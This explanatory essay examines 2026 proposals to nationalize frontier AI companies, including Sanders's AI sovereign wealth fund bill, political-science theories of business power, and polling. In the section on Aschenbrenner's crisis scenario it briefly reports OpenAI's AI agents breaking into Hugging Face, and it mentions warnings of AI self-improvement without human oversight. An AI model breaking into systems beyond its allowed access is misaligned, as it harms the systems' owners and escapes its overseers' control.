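# How AI companies resist nationalization politically, and whether they could prevent it

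## What nationalizing AI companies would mean and who has proposed it

A government nationalizes a private company when it takes ownership or control of it, with or without compensation. Governments have mostly done this to railways, coal mines, power grids, banks and oil fields. In 2026 American politicians began to discuss nationalizing frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. In June Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, proposed that the public take half the shares of the largest AI companies. Within days President Donald Trump, a Republican, talked about making the public a partner in the industry.

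Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said that month that he had spent half a year warning other technology bosses "we're going to be nationalized", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. People use "nationalization" loosely, and whether the companies could stop it by political means depends a good deal on which arrangement they mean. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, applied the term to Sanders's plan. Lichtenberg applied it even to the minority stakes that the Trump administration already holds in roughly 20 companies, by the count of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A company might welcome one of these arrangements and spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting another.

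### A scale of public control

It helps to put the options in order, from the weakest claim on a company to the strongest.

| Form of control | What the state gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Power to permit, forbid and punish, with no ownership | The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 |
| Share without votes | Part of the returns | A 5 percent stake in OpenAI, if it carried no votes |
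| Share with votes and board seats | Part of the returns and a say in decisions | The Sanders bill of June 2026 |
| Forced merger under supervision | One developer under public control in place of several rivals | Plans for a single national or international AI project |
| Full ownership | All the returns and all the decisions | French electricity after the Second World War |

The proposals here are ordered by ownership and control, not by how much a company would object. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would leave every share with its present owner but burden the industry more than a small public stake would. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had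 written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the department's head would also have complete access to the laboratories' data centers and full authority to define which AI counts as advanced. Regulation on that scale starts to look like controlling power, which is half of the definition of nationalization. Enacting the bill would take an ordinary act of Congress, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

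The government could also take a small share of a company. OpenAI has floated giving it 5 percent, in conversations that Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described as very preliminary. The Next Web (2026) noted that nobody has settled what votes those shares would carry or how they would fit with the OpenAI foundation's legal control of the business. The company would have to consent, but that may not be enough. The American Action Forum, in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, argued that Congress would at minimum have to create a wealth fund, name an agency to hold the shares and set rules for investing and selling. The forum is a free-market think tank that opposes the idea, so it has some reason to stress the obstacles.

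Its own account of recent deals suggests that a president can do quite a lot without a new law. The Trump administration has acquired stakes by converting agency loans into shares and by using the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. The latter also came up in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. In most of these deals, though, the government had something to offer in return. It got 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for an investment of $8.9 billion, according to Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?*. Ten percent of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $100 billion at the market price. Semafor, a news site, quoted Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute making the same point about AI valuations. It also reported that two of Trump's cabinet secretaries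 favored different vehicles for holding AI shares and that no decision had been made.

A "golden share" doesn't fit neatly into the order. Unlike a share without votes, it gives a government a veto over certain named decisions, even if the government owns little or nothing of the company. The administration took one in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan.

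Most proposals by American politicians in 2026 stop short of consolidation, the forced merger of several AI companies into one entity under public or international supervision. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would draw the leading laboratories into a single national security project before the end of the decade, perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud companies. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in 2023 and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). This international body would have the sole right to build the most advanced AI, and its member states would stop everyone else from doing so. Aschenbrenner's version could come about through defense contracts and pressure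 in a crisis, whereas the consortium would need a treaty and national laws to enforce it.

Governments that take full ownership of an industry have often consolidated it at the same time. Before France nationalized electricity in the 1940s, Hajdari writes, the industry consisted of roughly 200 generating companies, 100 transmission companies and 1,150 distributors, and two firms in Lyon competed by selling different kinds of current. The government combined them into a single state company, Électricité de France. The AI industry is far less fragmented, so it would be harder to argue that consolidating it would reduce waste. Advocates of a single AI project usually cite safety or national security instead.

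### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The most detailed American plan for public ownership is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18. He had previewed it in a floor speech on June 1, printed in the Congressional Record as *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). A sovereign wealth fund is a state-run investment fund. This one would be a public wealth fund, a narrower type that holds shares on behalf of citizens and pays out part of the returns.

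The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. Four lines of business count: AI data centers, the chips and other hardware that go into them, advanced robotics, and "AI services", which means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The tax would therefore cover many more businesses than the handful of frontier AI companies, including chip designers like Nvidia and probably many little-known data center builders. That breadth helps explain how Sanders arrives at a fund worth trillions, and it gives the bill many more opponents than a tax on three or four laboratories would have.

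Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, which is very fast for a corporate breakup of that size. The separated company could not share a parent, an officer or a joint venture with a non-AI business. The public would then own half of the AI company and none of its former parent's other businesses, such as search advertising.

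The companies would pay in newly issued stock, and to give the Treasury 50 percent of all shares, a company would have to issue as many new shares as it already has. For example, a company might have one billion shares worth $1,000 each, or $1 trillion in all, which is the top of the range OpenAI was aiming for in its stock market listing, according to The Financial Express. Issuing 500 million new shares would give the Treasury only a third of the total (500 million out of 1.5 billion), so the company would have to issue one billion. In general, if a company has N shares and the state is to end up with a fraction t of the total, the company has to issue tN/(1 − t) new shares, which equals N when t = 0.5.

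The company receives no money for the new shares, so it is still worth $1 trillion, but that value is now divided among two billion shares worth $500 each. An investor with 100 million shares goes from owning 10 percent of the company to 5 percent, and the value of those shares falls from $100 billion to $50 billion. A 5 percent stake would take about 53 million new shares and leave each old share worth $950. These figures may understate investors' losses because they assume the company's total value stays the same. Investors might well pay less for a company whose directors have aims besides profit.

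The proposal would also prevent companies from diluting the public's half by issuing new stock. Whenever a company issued shares, to investors or to its own employees, it would owe the Treasury an equal number. This could matter as much as the original tax because the industry is constantly raising money. Google's parent Alphabet alone had just raised its planned stock offerings to $84.75 billion, The Financial Express reported. If a company bought back privately held shares, the Treasury's portion would rise above 50 percent. The penalty for underpaying is calculated using 60 percent instead of 50.

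Calling this a tax has a legal effect, which may be the purpose. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but not when it collects an ordinary tax. Shareholders here would get no compensation, so companies would surely argue in court that a levy of half a firm's stock is actually a taking.

#### Who would vote the shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party. Besides a chair and vice-chair, the commission would have one seat each for labor, large-fund management, AI expertise, privacy and public safety. Members could not hold a stake in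 the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving.

Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says the president would choose from bipartisan lists. Under the bill itself, the Senate majority leader would draw up four of the lists and the Speaker of the House three, so if one party held both chambers, its leaders would write all seven. For five of the seats, the two leaders would have to consult senior members of the relevant committees from both parties, but they wouldn't have to follow the advice.

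The commission would vote the public's shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those shares allow. Those directors would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and would not be legally liable for doing so, even at other shareholders' expense. Sanders told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

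Holding half the stock would in practice give the commission most of the power at most of the companies, so it seems fair to count the bill as partial nationalization. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, said that the general approach of a tax payable in stock would not give the government a controlling stake, The Financial Express reported. That is true at exactly 50 percent, since the commission couldn't pass a resolution if every other shareholder opposed it. But it could block any resolution that needs a majority, and the other shareholders would rarely all vote the same way. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* records that the Defense Department became the largest shareholder in the rare-earth miner MP Materials with only 15 percent. The tax would also reach each class of stock in proportion, so a founder's special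 shares with extra votes would offer no protection.

The proposal would not consolidate the AI companies, and the commission could not use its votes to coordinate competitors. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule, since the public's directors at every company would have the same mandated goals and would tend to vote alike. That worry is reasonable, because a single owner with half the votes at every major AI company could produce some of the effects of a merger without ordering one.

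#### Selling shares and moving abroad

No payout from the fund may "require the sale or other disposition" of shares, which is a narrower restriction than the ban on selling stock described in news reports, including Roll Call's. It prevents Congress from forcing a sale to pay dividends but doesn't obviously prevent the commission from deciding to sell. A later commission friendlier to the industry might use that gap to shrink the public's holding, and the companies would have a strong incentive to encourage it.

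The rules against moving offshore target what tax lawyers call inversion, in which a foreign company acquires an American one, often on paper, so that the combined business counts as foreign. The bill would treat the new parent as American if the American company's old shareholders still own more than half of it, or if executives still run the group mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income is there. Groups with substantial business in the new home country are exempt, so a company prepared to move laboratories and staff could presumably avoid the rules. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square, a news service, predicted that the bill would drive companies abroad anyway.

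#### Checking the promised dividend

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 each for about 340 million people. If share prices halved, the payment would fall to about $515.

Finding the cash is harder. The fund would own stock, and Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from dividends. The public would own only half the shares, so the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit now. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, Lichtenberg reported. xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, but Anthropic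 was on pace for its first profitable quarter. Rinehart told Semafor that he expected no dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time".

The outlook is better for the fund as a whole, because it would include chipmakers and other suppliers, some of which are very profitable. Even so, if the companies paid out 1 percent of their market value a year, which is closer to what large American companies usually pay, the fund would collect $70 billion, or about $206 per person. The commission could make up the difference by selling shares, but it would lose the votes that come with them. Congress would also have to appropriate the money every year, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of checks. So the $1,000 is best read as what the fund's paper value might support if the AI companies became as profitable as their investors hope.

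### Where the bill stands

Sanders introduced the bill as S. 4825, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the same day. In mid-August, the legislation-tracking page *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (BillTrack50, 2026) still listed that referral as the last action and Sanders as the only sponsor. No cosponsor, hearing or vote was known by early December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

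Democrats will then control both chambers, which removes the reason Roll Call gave in June for thinking the bill unlikely to pass, but Trump could still veto it. The Senate can pass some tax measures by simple majority under a special budget procedure, but the rules of that procedure would probably exclude the commission and the forced breakups, which are the parts of the bill that give the public a say. Democrats also seem more interested in the bottom of the scale. After the November elections, Wilkins described the superintelligence ban, with its permits and inspections, as gaining support, though it was uncertain whether moderate Democrats would back even that.

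### The means of fighting back

AI companies don't need to do much to defeat a proposal with one sponsor. If a stronger proposal appeared, they would respond with counter-mobilization, which is organized political action by a threatened industry and its allies to defeat a proposal. Some of this is lobbying, or trying to persuade officials directly. Much of the rest happens through two kinds of organization that American law treats quite differently.

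Federal law bars corporations from giving money to candidates for Congress or the presidency, and in the 2026 elections an individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election. These limits do not apply to donations to a super PAC (political action committee), which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from corporations, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It can, for instance, buy $10 million of television advertising against a senator. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes their names. Federal contractors may not contribute, which restricts AI companies that sell to the government, but their executives and investors can give their own money.

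A 501(c)(4) nonprofit is an advocacy group that may lobby without limit and may also take part in elections, as long as elections aren't its main activity. It doesn't have to name its donors publicly. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report will list the nonprofit rather than the people or companies that fund it. An industry can use the super PAC to threaten politicians openly and the nonprofit to run campaigns that voters can't easily trace to the industry.

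The AI industry has both kinds, and most of them grew out of fights over regulation, so their record is only indirect evidence about nationalization. But Sanders already treats the companies' political spending as an obstacle to public ownership. In June he complained that their ability to spend against their political opponents was getting in the way of his talks with AI executives.

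## The view that organized companies can block nationalization

Sanders's complaint assumes that the companies' political spending works, at least as a threat. A broader version of that idea is that a rich and organized industry can stop Congress from taking it over. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Nationalization would cost the owners a great deal and give each citizen fairly little, so the owners will organize better than the public does.
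2. A bill has to pass many stages to become law in the United States, and its opponents need to stop it at only one.
3. Legislators fear well-funded opponents, so many will avoid the fight even if the industry never spends a dollar against them.
4. The government depends on the companies' technology and investment, so officials have their own reasons not to harm them.
5. Therefore a united industry can block nationalization, as long as nationalization requires a new law.

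In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson popularized the idea that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. The Sanders bill fits this only roughly, because its fund would be worth about $20,600 per American, which isn't little, though the yearly payments might be small. The losses would be much more concentrated than the gains. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the richest 1 percent's share of American public equities at 54 percent. If AI shares followed that pattern and Americans held them all, the richest 1 percent would lose about $1.1 million each.

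Congress has so many stages that even a bill that no group opposes can fail. In 2000 the House voted, with two members against, to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish–American War. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) recounts that nearly 100 groups backed the repeal and none organized against it. But the Senate had other priorities, and by the next Congress the budget surplus had disappeared, which ended the repeal's chances.

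This helps opponents because they can make a bill much less likely to become law by targeting one stage. Suppose a bill must clear five stages (a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then the president) and has a 70 percent chance at each. Its overall chance of becoming law is about 17 percent. If opponents cut its chance at one stage to 20 percent, its overall chance falls to about 5 percent. This example exaggerates the effect, because one party often controls several stages. Still, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators are usually enough to stop one.

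### How spending could deter legislators

Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, argued in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that the AI industry's super PACs can influence Congress without winning many elections. One junior member of Congress would hardly affect AI law, she said, but the winning side could use its victories to threaten other candidates.

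Leading the Future, a super PAC funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised more than $75 million by July. That is about $160,000 for each of the roughly 470 congressional seats up for election in 2026, which would frighten few legislators. But the industry's groups can also concentrate their money on a few races, and legislators can't know in advance whether theirs will be among them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote AI safety rules, said opponents in the industry had spent over $10 million on his race for Congress.

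This kind of deterrence probably works best while a proposal has few supporters. If 218 House members, a bare majority, backed a bill, $75 million would come to about $344,000 per member. Deterrence is also very hard to measure, since a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record of the decision. White was talking about regulation, but the threat should carry over to nationalization, and perhaps grow, because the owners would have more to lose.

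### Instrumental and structural power

Lobbying and campaign spending are forms of instrumental power, which business gains by deliberate political action. Business also has structural power, because governments depend on its investment, jobs or technology. The classic account of structural power is Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977). Private firms in a market economy decide where, when and how much to invest, and they invest only if they expect a profit. Lindblom argued that if a law threatens profits, firms invest less, jobs disappear and voters blame the government. Politicians foresee this and drop the law, even without any lobbying. He concluded that business has a "privileged position" in politics, and compared the market to a prison for policymakers.

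Critics pointed out that governments often do things most businesses oppose. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, answer that structural power varies, depending on whether politicians believe a firm would withdraw its investment, and therefore on how easily the firm can move. A government can also learn from the threat only that investors are unhappy, not what to do instead, so firms still need lobbyists to shape the details of a law.

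Their main example is the American welfare state. Before the Great Depression, the states made most social policy and feared that employers would move elsewhere. In the 1930s the federal government took over much of it, which made moving far less of a threat. Employers then had to rely on lobbying in a hostile political climate and failed to stop the Social Security Act.

AI companies seem to have considerable structural power. WYSU credits the industry with most of the stock market's recent gains and a sizable part of American economic growth. But nationalization would be a federal act, so a company would have to leave the country to escape it. Moving researchers abroad would be easier than moving data centers.

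A private company can refuse to build if the government taxes it heavily. Public ownership would weaken that threat, because the government could order the company to build, as long as the government could find the money and keep the staff. So I expect structural power to matter most before a takeover, when investors might stop funding data centers as soon as a bill looked likely to pass.

### Evidence from 98 issues in Washington

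Baumgartner and colleagues sampled lobbying issues instead of choosing famous cases, which dominate stories about lobbying and are famous partly because something dramatic happened. They picked organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, identified 214 "sides" that each wanted a particular outcome, and followed every issue for about four years.

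Policy had not changed after two years on 68 of the 98 issues, and on 58 it still had not changed after four. Money was a weak predictor of which side won. The side that gave more in campaign contributions got its way on 47 percent of the issues that allowed a comparison, and the side that spent more on lobbying did so on 52 percent. According to a synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

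Money can still help. Rich groups often oppose other rich groups and ally with poor ones, so the two sides tend to have similar resources. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance. On seven of these, the richer side was defending existing policy, and it lost once. The estimated chance of success was higher for sides with more resources relative to their opponents. From the 20th to the 80th percentile of this measure, the chance that defenders of existing policy would succeed after two years rose from 76 to 94 percent. For challengers, the chance of winning at least a modest change rose from 17 to 32 percent.

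This supports the conclusion that companies can block nationalization more than the usual explanation of why they can. Private ownership is the existing policy, so the companies start with a large advantage. Their odds are good before they spend anything, and spending money would improve them.

The president made a bigger difference. Defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of preserving it for two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it was. The administration pushed for change on only 12 issues, and presidents may choose fights they expect to win, so the true effect could be smaller. Even so, opposition from the president is probably a greater threat to an AI company than opposition from dozens of senators.

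This evidence concerns ordinary federal policy and bears on nationalization only indirectly. The closest case is probably a proposal to let manufacturers make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying the patent holders. A drug industry lobbyist objected that it "confiscates our patents". The drug companies had more resources than the activists supporting the proposal, and Congress dropped it from a trade bill. President Clinton then enacted it by executive order.

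### When the public is watching

Other political scientists think business wins mainly when voters aren't paying attention. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters care about these rules, so legislators deferred to managers. The managers' influence came from that deference and from skilled lobbying, "not campaign donations". The book contrasts takeover rules with executive pay, which voters do care about. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes Culpepper's summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

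Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) also challenges the idea that unity makes business strong. Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, had taken a position. According to the policy journal American Affairs, the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Voters often notice the issues that unite business, which gives politicians a reason to resist.

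Baumgartner and colleagues found no significant relationship between salience and policy change. This doesn't contradict Culpepper and Smith, who asked whether business got what it wanted, not whether policy changed. Businesses were on both sides of most of the 98 issues in Baumgartner's study, so a change could be a victory for some of them.

Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that publicity can help a government divide an industry. After the financial crisis, each of Britain's large banks focused on its own problems once it was clear that the government would impose harsh reforms on them. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks and campaigned to renationalize finance, but it kept making deals with the German carmakers on which its economic growth depended. Structural power protected the carmakers because the government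 thought it needed them.

Companies can also win public political fights. Swiss companies united against a proposed inheritance tax, argued that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms, and helped turn voters against it. An AI company might similarly argue that nationalization would hurt people's pension savings, but it would then have to persuade voters, and most of its usual advantages over other groups would matter less.

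### What the theories predict for a nationalization bill

The theories imply different outcomes if Congress were to seriously consider a bill to take half of each large AI company. They also imply different conditions under which the companies would lose.

| Theory | What would happen to the bill | When the companies would be weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental power | Few legislators sponsor it, and it dies in committee | Many legislators back it at once |
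| Structural power (Lindblom, Hacker and Pierson) | Officials abandon it early for fear of losing investment | They can't credibly leave, or the state can fund the work |
| Status quo advantage (Baumgartner and colleagues) | It probably fails, whichever side spends more | The president pushes for it |
| Quiet politics (Culpepper) | The companies lose influence over the main vote but keep it over details | Voters keep paying attention |
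| Business unity (Smith) | A united business lobby defeats it only with public support | Most voters want public ownership |

We can't tell from the history of the Sanders bill which theory is right. Its lack of progress fits several of them, but it also fits the simpler explanation that most Democrats prefer regulation. Hacker and Pierson warn against inferring that a group caused an outcome just because the group likes it. A bill with the president's support, or one that most voters strongly wanted, would be a much better test.

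Congress probably couldn't take half of OpenAI without the public noticing, but many of the provisions that determine how much control the public gets are technical. They include whether the shares carry votes, which companies owe the tax, and when the commission may sell. On Culpepper's theory, companies should have the most success influencing these provisions. Employers did soften the effects of the Social Security Act after it passed, though its broad framework survived. If Congress passed nationalization but AI companies got the shares' voting rights removed, the policy would be much closer to a tax.

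I think a nationalization bill would almost certainly fail without the president's support, but only partly because of the companies' political spending.

### Company resistance in writing on AI governance

Some writers on AI governance treat resistance from companies as an obstacle to a single government project. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 article from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that total nationalization is unlikely partly because it would provoke "massive legal and political resistance". Google, Microsoft and Meta have built their long-term plans around advanced AI and closely integrated their AI laboratories with the rest of their businesses, so taking the laboratories would damage the whole company and its share price. The article predicts that the government will get most of what it wants by other means, such as security rules, contracts and limits on customers,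 and will take ownership only as a last resort. In this argument, resistance matters because the government has easier options, so it would matter less if those options stopped working.

Bostrom wants to make nationalization harder by having AI companies sell shares widely, including to foreign governments, and place data centers in several countries. American leaders would also publicly promise not to nationalize the companies. Powerful shareholders would then have personal reasons to defend the companies' property rights. I'm less sure this would work in Congress. Foreign owners can't vote or donate in American elections, and a politician could easily cite their holdings as a reason for a takeover. With shares spread widely, each owner would also lose less in a takeover and so, by Olson's reasoning, have less reason to fight it.

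Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is another prominent argument against assuming that governments will merge the laboratories. Its reasons are that the market may support several developers, that antitrust law discourages monopolies, and that the government can meet its security needs through defense contracts and partnerships. It does not cite resistance by the companies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* even predicts that if a private company builds AGI first, its government will step in and end up leading the project.

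An administration might not need a new law to nationalize AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might let a president create a centralized project by compelling companies to accept defense contracts. The companies could challenge such an order in court, but their ability to stop a bill in Congress would help them little.

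## The view that a crisis or public anger would override the companies

Lobbying and campaign money work only while politicians have no stronger reason to go against the companies. There are two arguments that AI will give them one. The first is that AI will matter so much to national security that the government will take charge whatever the companies want. The second is that voters will turn against the industry and politicians will follow. People often treat these as one argument, but they would probably lead to different policies, because a government that fears losing a war wants more AI quickly, while one that fears its voters may want less.

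### A takeover in a security crisis

Aschenbrenner gives the best-known version of the security argument in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that AI much smarter than people would be the most powerful weapon in the world, that startups couldn't protect it from Chinese spies, and that officials wouldn't leave a chief executive in command of it. He expects officials to ignore the problem while it seems speculative, but to change their minds quickly after a frightening demonstration or the discovery that China has infiltrated a laboratory. He calls almost all other AI politics "a sideshow".

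His model is the spring of 2020, when the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated money equal to more than a tenth of the country's annual output. This shows how fast Congress can move in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that Congress would take ownership of companies, since it used much of that money to keep private businesses going without taking them over.

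The essay's predictions have dates, so we can check them. The essay predicts that by 2025 or 2026, AI would beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. The mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028, the government would have its own AI project, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site, and superintelligence would arrive by 2030.

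The technical half of this has held up well. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) replied that the assumptions behind such early dates needed more scrutiny, but AI's progress since then has made that objection much weaker. Lichtenberg reported that in May 2026 Anthropic's revenue alone was approaching an annual rate of $47 billion.

The political half is less clear. By the fall of 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). But Trump opposed a slowdown. His executive order of June 2 asked, but did not require, companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. He had backed out of a reportedly stronger order a few weeks earlier.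 By early December the laboratories had not merged, and the government had announced no project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes.

One of his suggested triggers was an AI system hacking critical infrastructure by itself. Something milder happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Popularist Public Ownership* (People's Policy Project, 2026) lists the break-in among the reasons for growing public concern. The break-in led to warnings and demands for regulation, but not to a government takeover. A break-in at a hospital network or a power grid would be a better test of his view.

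It's too early to call the prediction wrong. It gives dates as late as 2028 for a government project, and Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late. The American atomic bomb project also started slowly. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

The kind of takeover he has in mind matters more for the companies, and it needn't be "literal nationalization". The laboratories might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, and would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Private firms would still develop civilian uses once the emergency had passed. Congress would have to appropriate trillions of dollars, which would give opponents a chance to stop the project, but the companies would receive much of that money and might well lobby for it.

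The companies in Aschenbrenner's scenario hardly resist, so even if he is right, the scenario is little evidence of whether the state could overcome determined resistance. Governments' wartime seizures of unwilling companies are better evidence.

### Anger at the industry

In a June 2026 warning about voters, Karp said on the technology talk show TBPN that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the frontier laboratories, and that too many of his peers assumed America would never do it. He put part of the blame on how companies explain layoffs, saying executives might as well "go sign up for Bernie Sanders' manifesto" if they credit AI for job cuts that a competitor actually forced.

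Lichtenberg reported that by early June technology companies had laid off more than 142,000 people in 2026, and that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20 percent below its 2024 peak. Karp was trying to change his peers' behavior, which gave him a reason to make the danger sound close. His account also implies that the companies could reduce the anger fairly easily by no longer boasting about the jobs they cut.

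Sacks has made the related charge that AI companies invite a takeover by describing their technology as catastrophic and then racing to build it. A company can't easily tell the public that its product may be uncontrollable and should also remain its private property. In the week of Karp's interview, Anthropic warned that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight and joined OpenAI in asking Congress for more safeguards.

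But a frightened public might accept the safeguards on offer, and a company that believes its own warnings can't easily stop giving them. The bigger difficulty may be that few people trust the companies' motives. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults why AI companies propose regulations for their own industry. Only 9 percent thought the main purpose was to protect the public, while 43 percent thought it was to benefit the companies.

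The anger crosses party lines. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the populist right, has attacked AI companies on his *War Room* show for stealing copyrighted work, destroying jobs and concentrating power in a few unelected people. Sanders makes much the same complaints. In September both appeared at the "Pro-Human Assembly", a Washington conference organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (Janssen, 2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*).

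They agree more clearly on whom they oppose than on what to do. At the conference, Casar drew loud applause for proposing to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, but Janssen thought it was unclear what action would follow. Republican lawmakers had already tried to constrain the industry over job losses and child safety, and the White House had rebuffed them. These measures would all limit the companies, and support for them doesn't show whether many of Bannon's listeners want the federal government to own half of OpenAI.

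### What pollsters asked

Pollsters have asked Americans about at least four things: regulation, the pace of AI, a public stake in the companies, and full public ownership. Fox News (2025) asked registered voters whether to develop AI carefully or quickly, and Balara (2025) reports the results in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Mousicos (2026) covers voters' opposition to superintelligence in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

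| Subject | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Verasight: 1,690 adults, June 18–19, 2026 | Should the federal government be able to block an AI system found to pose a risk? | 81% support, 19% oppose |
| Pace | Ortutay and Sanders, on an AP-NORC poll of adults published in October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
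| Pace | Fox News: 1,001 registered voters, December 12–15, 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |
| Limits on development | Mousicos, on a poll of voters published in October 2026 | Views on companies building superintelligent AI | More than half oppose it |
| Public stake | Verasight: 849 of the same adults | Should AI companies have to give half their stock to a publicly owned fund, as "a Senator" proposed? | 69% support, 32% oppose |
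| Public stake | Verasight: the other 841 | The same, naming Bernie Sanders | 64% support, 36% oppose |
| Full public ownership | People's Policy Project: Democratic voters, September 2026 | Public ownership and operation of AI | Far more support than oppose |

Only the last three rows concern nationalization. Saying that AI is moving "too fast" is an opinion about pace and doesn't imply support for any particular policy. The share of people who give that answer also varies. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

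Support for the stock transfer is surprisingly high for a plan to take half of an industry, and naming Sanders did little to reduce it. The five-point gap between the two versions could be chance in groups of this size. But people had to choose between support and opposition, and many of those who backed the transfer probably had no settled view of it. When Verasight asked the same sample whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, and allowed "I'm not sure" as an answer, 35 percent chose it, 49 percent chose the government and 15 percent chose the companies.

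The question also described the most attractive part of the plan, "a fund owned by the American public". It did not mention the government's votes on company boards or what the new shares would do to the value of existing ones in people's pension accounts, and an industry campaign would focus almost entirely on those two points.

CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) gives some idea of what such a campaign might do. CSAIP, a group that develops economic policies for AI, and the pollster Blue Rose Research showed people very short arguments for and against 79 economic policies and asked them to choose a side. Sixty-one of the policies still had more supporters than opponents. But policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those on ownership and governance, which were also less familiar to respondents. Real campaigns last months, and one side may have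 far more money. A public stake might keep its majority support through a real campaign, but 64 to 69 percent is probably close to the most it would get.

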